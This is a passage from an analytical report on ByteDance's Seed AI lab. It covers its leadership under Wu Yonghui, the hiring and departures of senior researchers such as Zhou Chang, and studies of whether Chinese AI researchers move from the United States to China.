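Zhang's influence is considerable. The ambition to reach the highest possible level of intelligence and the refusal to distil are both associated with him. According to 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*, the investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang spends half his time on Seed. Xu was urging the head of a robotics company to spend less time on daily management, so the figure is better taken as an illustration than a measurement. Wu also lacks the authority to set the budget. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), a 36Kr publication's account of Zhu's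 talk, cites a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. The second figure is about four times its 2025 spending.

Wu inherited a team that was already good at engineering, though its groups cooperated badly. Some of Seed's best technical work predates Wu's appointment. Zhu's examples included MegaScale, a system ByteDance built in 2023 for stable training on many chips. VeRL, from 2024, is reinforcement learning software that other developers now use widely. At the end of 2024, Seed researchers proposed Hyper-Connections, which widen the path by which information passes between a model's layers. DeepSeek later extended the idea and used it in its V4 model.

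The same caution applies to Seed's failures. Wu had been at ByteDance for less than a year when the Doubao 2.0 run stalled, and a shortage of training data takes a long time to correct. The very large model now reported to be in pre-training will be a fairer test of his leadership, because Seed is building it with the data and reinforcement learning departments that he has overseen since August. Keeping its training stable will be harder than it was for Doubao 2.0, but another three-month delay would be much harder to blame on the organisation he inherited.

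## What hires and departures show about competition for researchers

Commentators soon used Wu's move as evidence that Chinese companies could now hire senior researchers from leading American laboratories. In February 2025 Pandaily called it a "significant turning point". One appointment shows that such a move is possible, but not that it is common or that most researchers who move go in that direction. The claim also combines a change of employer with a move to China and a transfer of know-how, and only the change of employer is well established in Wu's case.

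### Who joined Seed and who left

Seed had already hired a senior researcher from Google before Wu. Jiang Lu, who had led Google's VideoPoet project on video generation, joined in February 2024, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Qiao Siyuan, who had worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, arrived in 2025, after Wu. ByteDance also recruited from Chinese competitors. Zhou Chang, one of the technical leaders of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huang Wenhao of 01.ai both joined in August 2024.

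All four have since left, as has Gu Quanquan, a machine learning researcher from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| Researcher | Previous employer | Joined | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu Quanquan | UCLA | 2023 | June 2026 | Unclear |
| Jiang Lu | Google | February 2024 | 2025 | Apple |
| Zhou Chang | Alibaba | August 2024 | October 2026, by most accounts | Reportedly a start-up |
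| Huang Wenhao | 01.ai | August 2024 | October 2026 | Possibly a start-up |
| Qiao Siyuan | Google | 2025 | By November 2025 | Meta |

Gu's departure is the best documented, since Gu announced it on X. 钛媒体's *顾全全离开字节Seed，豆包收费是一条暗线* (2026) describes Gu's work at Seed on predicting and designing proteins and, from early 2025, on pre-training language models. Reports of Huang's departure rely on unnamed sources. The first, 申妈的朋友圈's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职* (2026), appeared on 19 October and described a start-up only as a rumour. By then Huang was in charge of evaluating Seed's models.

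These cases show that movement between Google and Seed was not one-way. Both of the recruits from Google in the table later left for large American companies, Qiao after less than a year at Seed. Qiao's arrival may show that a Chinese company can attract staff from an American laboratory, but the move to Meta is equally good evidence that an American company can win them back. The cases can't give a departure rate, because most of them made the news when the person left.

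### What ByteDance offered

In 2024 ByteDance started the Top Seed programme, through which it recruited Qin Yujia and other new doctoral graduates. 雷峰网 reported pay of a million yuan a year (about $140,000) or more for some recruits. On its *Top Seed Talent Program* page, ByteDance promises computing power, large datasets, experienced mentors and "top pay for top talents".

Experienced researchers could earn much more. Zhou's pay was reportedly eight figures, presumably meaning at least 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. 字母榜 described this as the total package, whereas 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* described it as annual salary. The difference could be large if the package covered several years. Neither account gives a source for the figure.

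Seed's staff also have their own equity scheme, called "Doubao shares", according to 邓 and 张. In the December 2026 talk they reported, Zhu Wenjia said that ByteDance had abolished targets and performance reviews in Seed Edge. At its launch, Seed Edge had offered only a longer wait before assessment. The change is a real concession to researchers whose projects may fail, but it covers only one part of Seed.

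Computing power was harder to guarantee. 钛媒体, citing LatePost, reported that even ByteDance could no longer supply enough for many lines of research at once. Recruits had reportedly heard they could lead the field with their own innovations. That promise is hard to keep when a laboratory uses most of its chips to train one very large model. The concentration Wu favoured may be necessary to train such a model, but it also gives senior people with other ideas a reason to leave.

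### Conflicting accounts of Zhou's exit

Zhou's departure is the most prominent of Seed's losses, and its details are the least certain. On 26 October 2026 a person close to ByteDance told The Paper that Zhou had not left, according to 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026). Five days later Z Finance reported that he had left to found a company in "physical AI", which applies AI to robots and other machines. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) repeated this and noted that ByteDance had not responded. The denial and the report could both be true if Zhou formally resigned in between. A Seed insider quoted by 钛媒体 said he had repeatedly planned to leave before and then changed his mind.

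Commentators disagree about why Zhou left. 字母榜's *周畅庞天宇离职，多模态生成失宠了吗？* (2026) links his exit with that of Pang Tianyu, a senior researcher who left Tencent after less than nine months, and argues that large companies were losing interest in generating images and video. Such models use a lot of computing power, and their quality is hard to score automatically. More than 1,000 people reportedly judged the output of ByteDance's Seedance video models.

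钛媒体 presents it instead as a lost argument over technical direction. Zhou wanted to start from models that understand images and add the ability to generate them. Zeng Yan, who took over much of Zhou's work, started from video generation and favoured much larger models. 钛媒体 calls the outcome a victory for ByteDance's home-grown staff over outsiders.

Zeng's promotion counts against the first explanation, since she became known for video generation. Seedance's overseas revenue had also reportedly risen almost fivefold in six months. The contrast between insiders and outsiders is too simple as well. Zeng took her master's degree in Montreal, and Wu and Zhou, both outsiders, had backed her larger video model.

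According to all the accounts, Zhou's responsibilities shrank in August 2026, when Seed reorganised. That may have led him to leave, but investors' money may have mattered as much. 字母榜 put the valuations of start-ups founded by people leaving ByteDance at $200 million to $1.5 billion. In December, 雷峰网 still considered a direct link between the reorganisation and Zhou's plans unproven.

### How many people Seed lost

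In April 2026 DoNews reported that more than 70 people had left Seed in about a year and that 30 had taken AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. It did not say who had counted them. Its headline said that other companies had poached 70 people, but its summary said only that they had left, which could include start-up founders and people with no new job.

If Seed had about 1,000 people, as 雷峰网 estimated, it lost roughly 7% of them in a year. If it had 1,500, as Tech Buzz China estimated, it lost about 5%. Both estimates of its size came after the departures, so the percentages are rough, but neither suggests an exodus. KrASIA's *ByteDance expands hiring for US AI team* reported in February 2026 that Seed was also looking for nearly 100 people in the United States alone, more than the total reported loss.

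A low overall departure rate can still hide serious losses among top researchers, because one person who knows why a large training run keeps failing may be harder to replace than ten competent engineers. GMT8Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025) reported that seven core researchers left in 2025, including Jiang, Qiao and Tian Zhi, a mentor on the Top Seed programme.

If the April figures are right, Tencent hired about two-fifths of those who left. It has also recruited from the United States. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher hired in 2025, runs Tencent's language model department, which absorbed the company's image and video model department in July 2026. His appointment is the closest parallel to Wu's, because both men moved from a leading American laboratory to a post with control over a Chinese company's main models. But Yao was not a vice president at OpenAI,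 so his move does not show that executives of Wu's rank were leaving in large numbers.

### Studies of larger groups

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, measured how often such moves happened in one group. An earlier study had randomly chosen 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted for the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up those 100 people in 2025, using public sources such as LinkedIn and personal websites.

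A study of 100 Chinese researchers who were working in the United States by 2019 found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three at institutions in other countries. About 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, so the result does not suggest a mass return. But the sample is small, and the true rate of departure to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The study also excludes anyone who arrived after 2019 and does not capture changes in 2026.

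There are signs that Chinese employers have become more attractive since then. Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from May, describes recruiters in Beijing courting Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI. This is good evidence of demand, but we can infer little from it about how many people accepted.

Even a few people can matter a great deal. One of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. 钛媒体 judged Seed to be clearly behind Moonshot in coding and agents. Two others in the study took leadership roles at large technology companies, as Wu did.

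The larger change may be among researchers who never leave China. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Over the same period, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to nearly half, and more of them were choosing to stay in China, according to the 2022 study.

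DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a laboratory built largely on such people. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

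The 70.3% is consistent with the finding that only ten in 100 left the United States for Chinese institutions, because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where people in America went, while Johnston and Zegart studied people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were, as expected, in China. Their figure describes DeepSeek's staff, not the chance that a Chinese researcher in California will go home.

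Their results support the view that a Chinese laboratory can become a leading one without many hires like Wu. But experience abroad was relevant even at DeepSeek. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, a smaller share than among all authors. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, although a few very famous papers can raise such an average considerably.

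### Whether Wu moved to China

Sheehan and Zhuang classify employers by where they are headquartered, so Wu's move counts as a departure to a Chinese institution even though he may well still work in California.

Tech Buzz China lists San Jose at the end of Wu's career history without giving a source, and also labels him a "returnee". An unsigned directory entry, *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)*, says he is based in San Jose. It shares Tech Buzz China's estimate of 1,500 staff and much of its biography, so the two may not be independent. Neither quotes Wu or ByteDance.

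The location is plausible because Seed does research there. ByteDance's job advertisement *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)-Seed* is for a post in San Jose that includes work on pre-training and post-training. Wu could also divide his time between California and China, which would explain why one profile includes both descriptions. His move is good evidence that a Chinese company can hire a Google vice president, but unless Wu or the company confirms that he works in China, it isn't good evidence that such a company can persuade one to live there.

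Whether Wu moved to China or stayed in San Jose matters for policy. If he stayed, visas and the attractions of life in China may have had little to do with his decision. ByteDance would have competed for him much as Meta or Apple might, with money, authority and interesting work.

### What know-how Wu could have taken

A researcher can take experience to a new employer without taking code, data or confidential documents. Wu had seen how Google organised large projects and which approaches failed, and much of that knowledge would be useful anywhere. There is no public evidence that he took confidential material from Google.

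Training of Doubao 2.0 stalled and Seed still trails the leading laboratories, which gives little reason to think that Wu arrived with a ready-made recipe for a model like Gemini. His experience may still have been valuable, since nobody knows how Seed would have done without him. But a laboratory's effectiveness also depends heavily on its data, software, chips and established teams, which one person cannot bring along.

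A group that moves together can bring more than a single hire. Zhou reportedly came to ByteDance with more than a dozen former Alibaba colleagues, and Alibaba began arbitration over non-compete terms. The arbitration suggests Alibaba thought it was losing something more valuable than one manager, though the dispute alone does not show what the group knew or used.

Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. In October 2025 researchers at Seed Edge released Ouro, a model that passes information through the same layers several times to get more computation from them. According to 邓 and 张, reports emerged almost a year later that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar architecture. OpenAI may have developed it independently, but its researchers could also have read about Ouro without the company hiring anyone from ByteDance.
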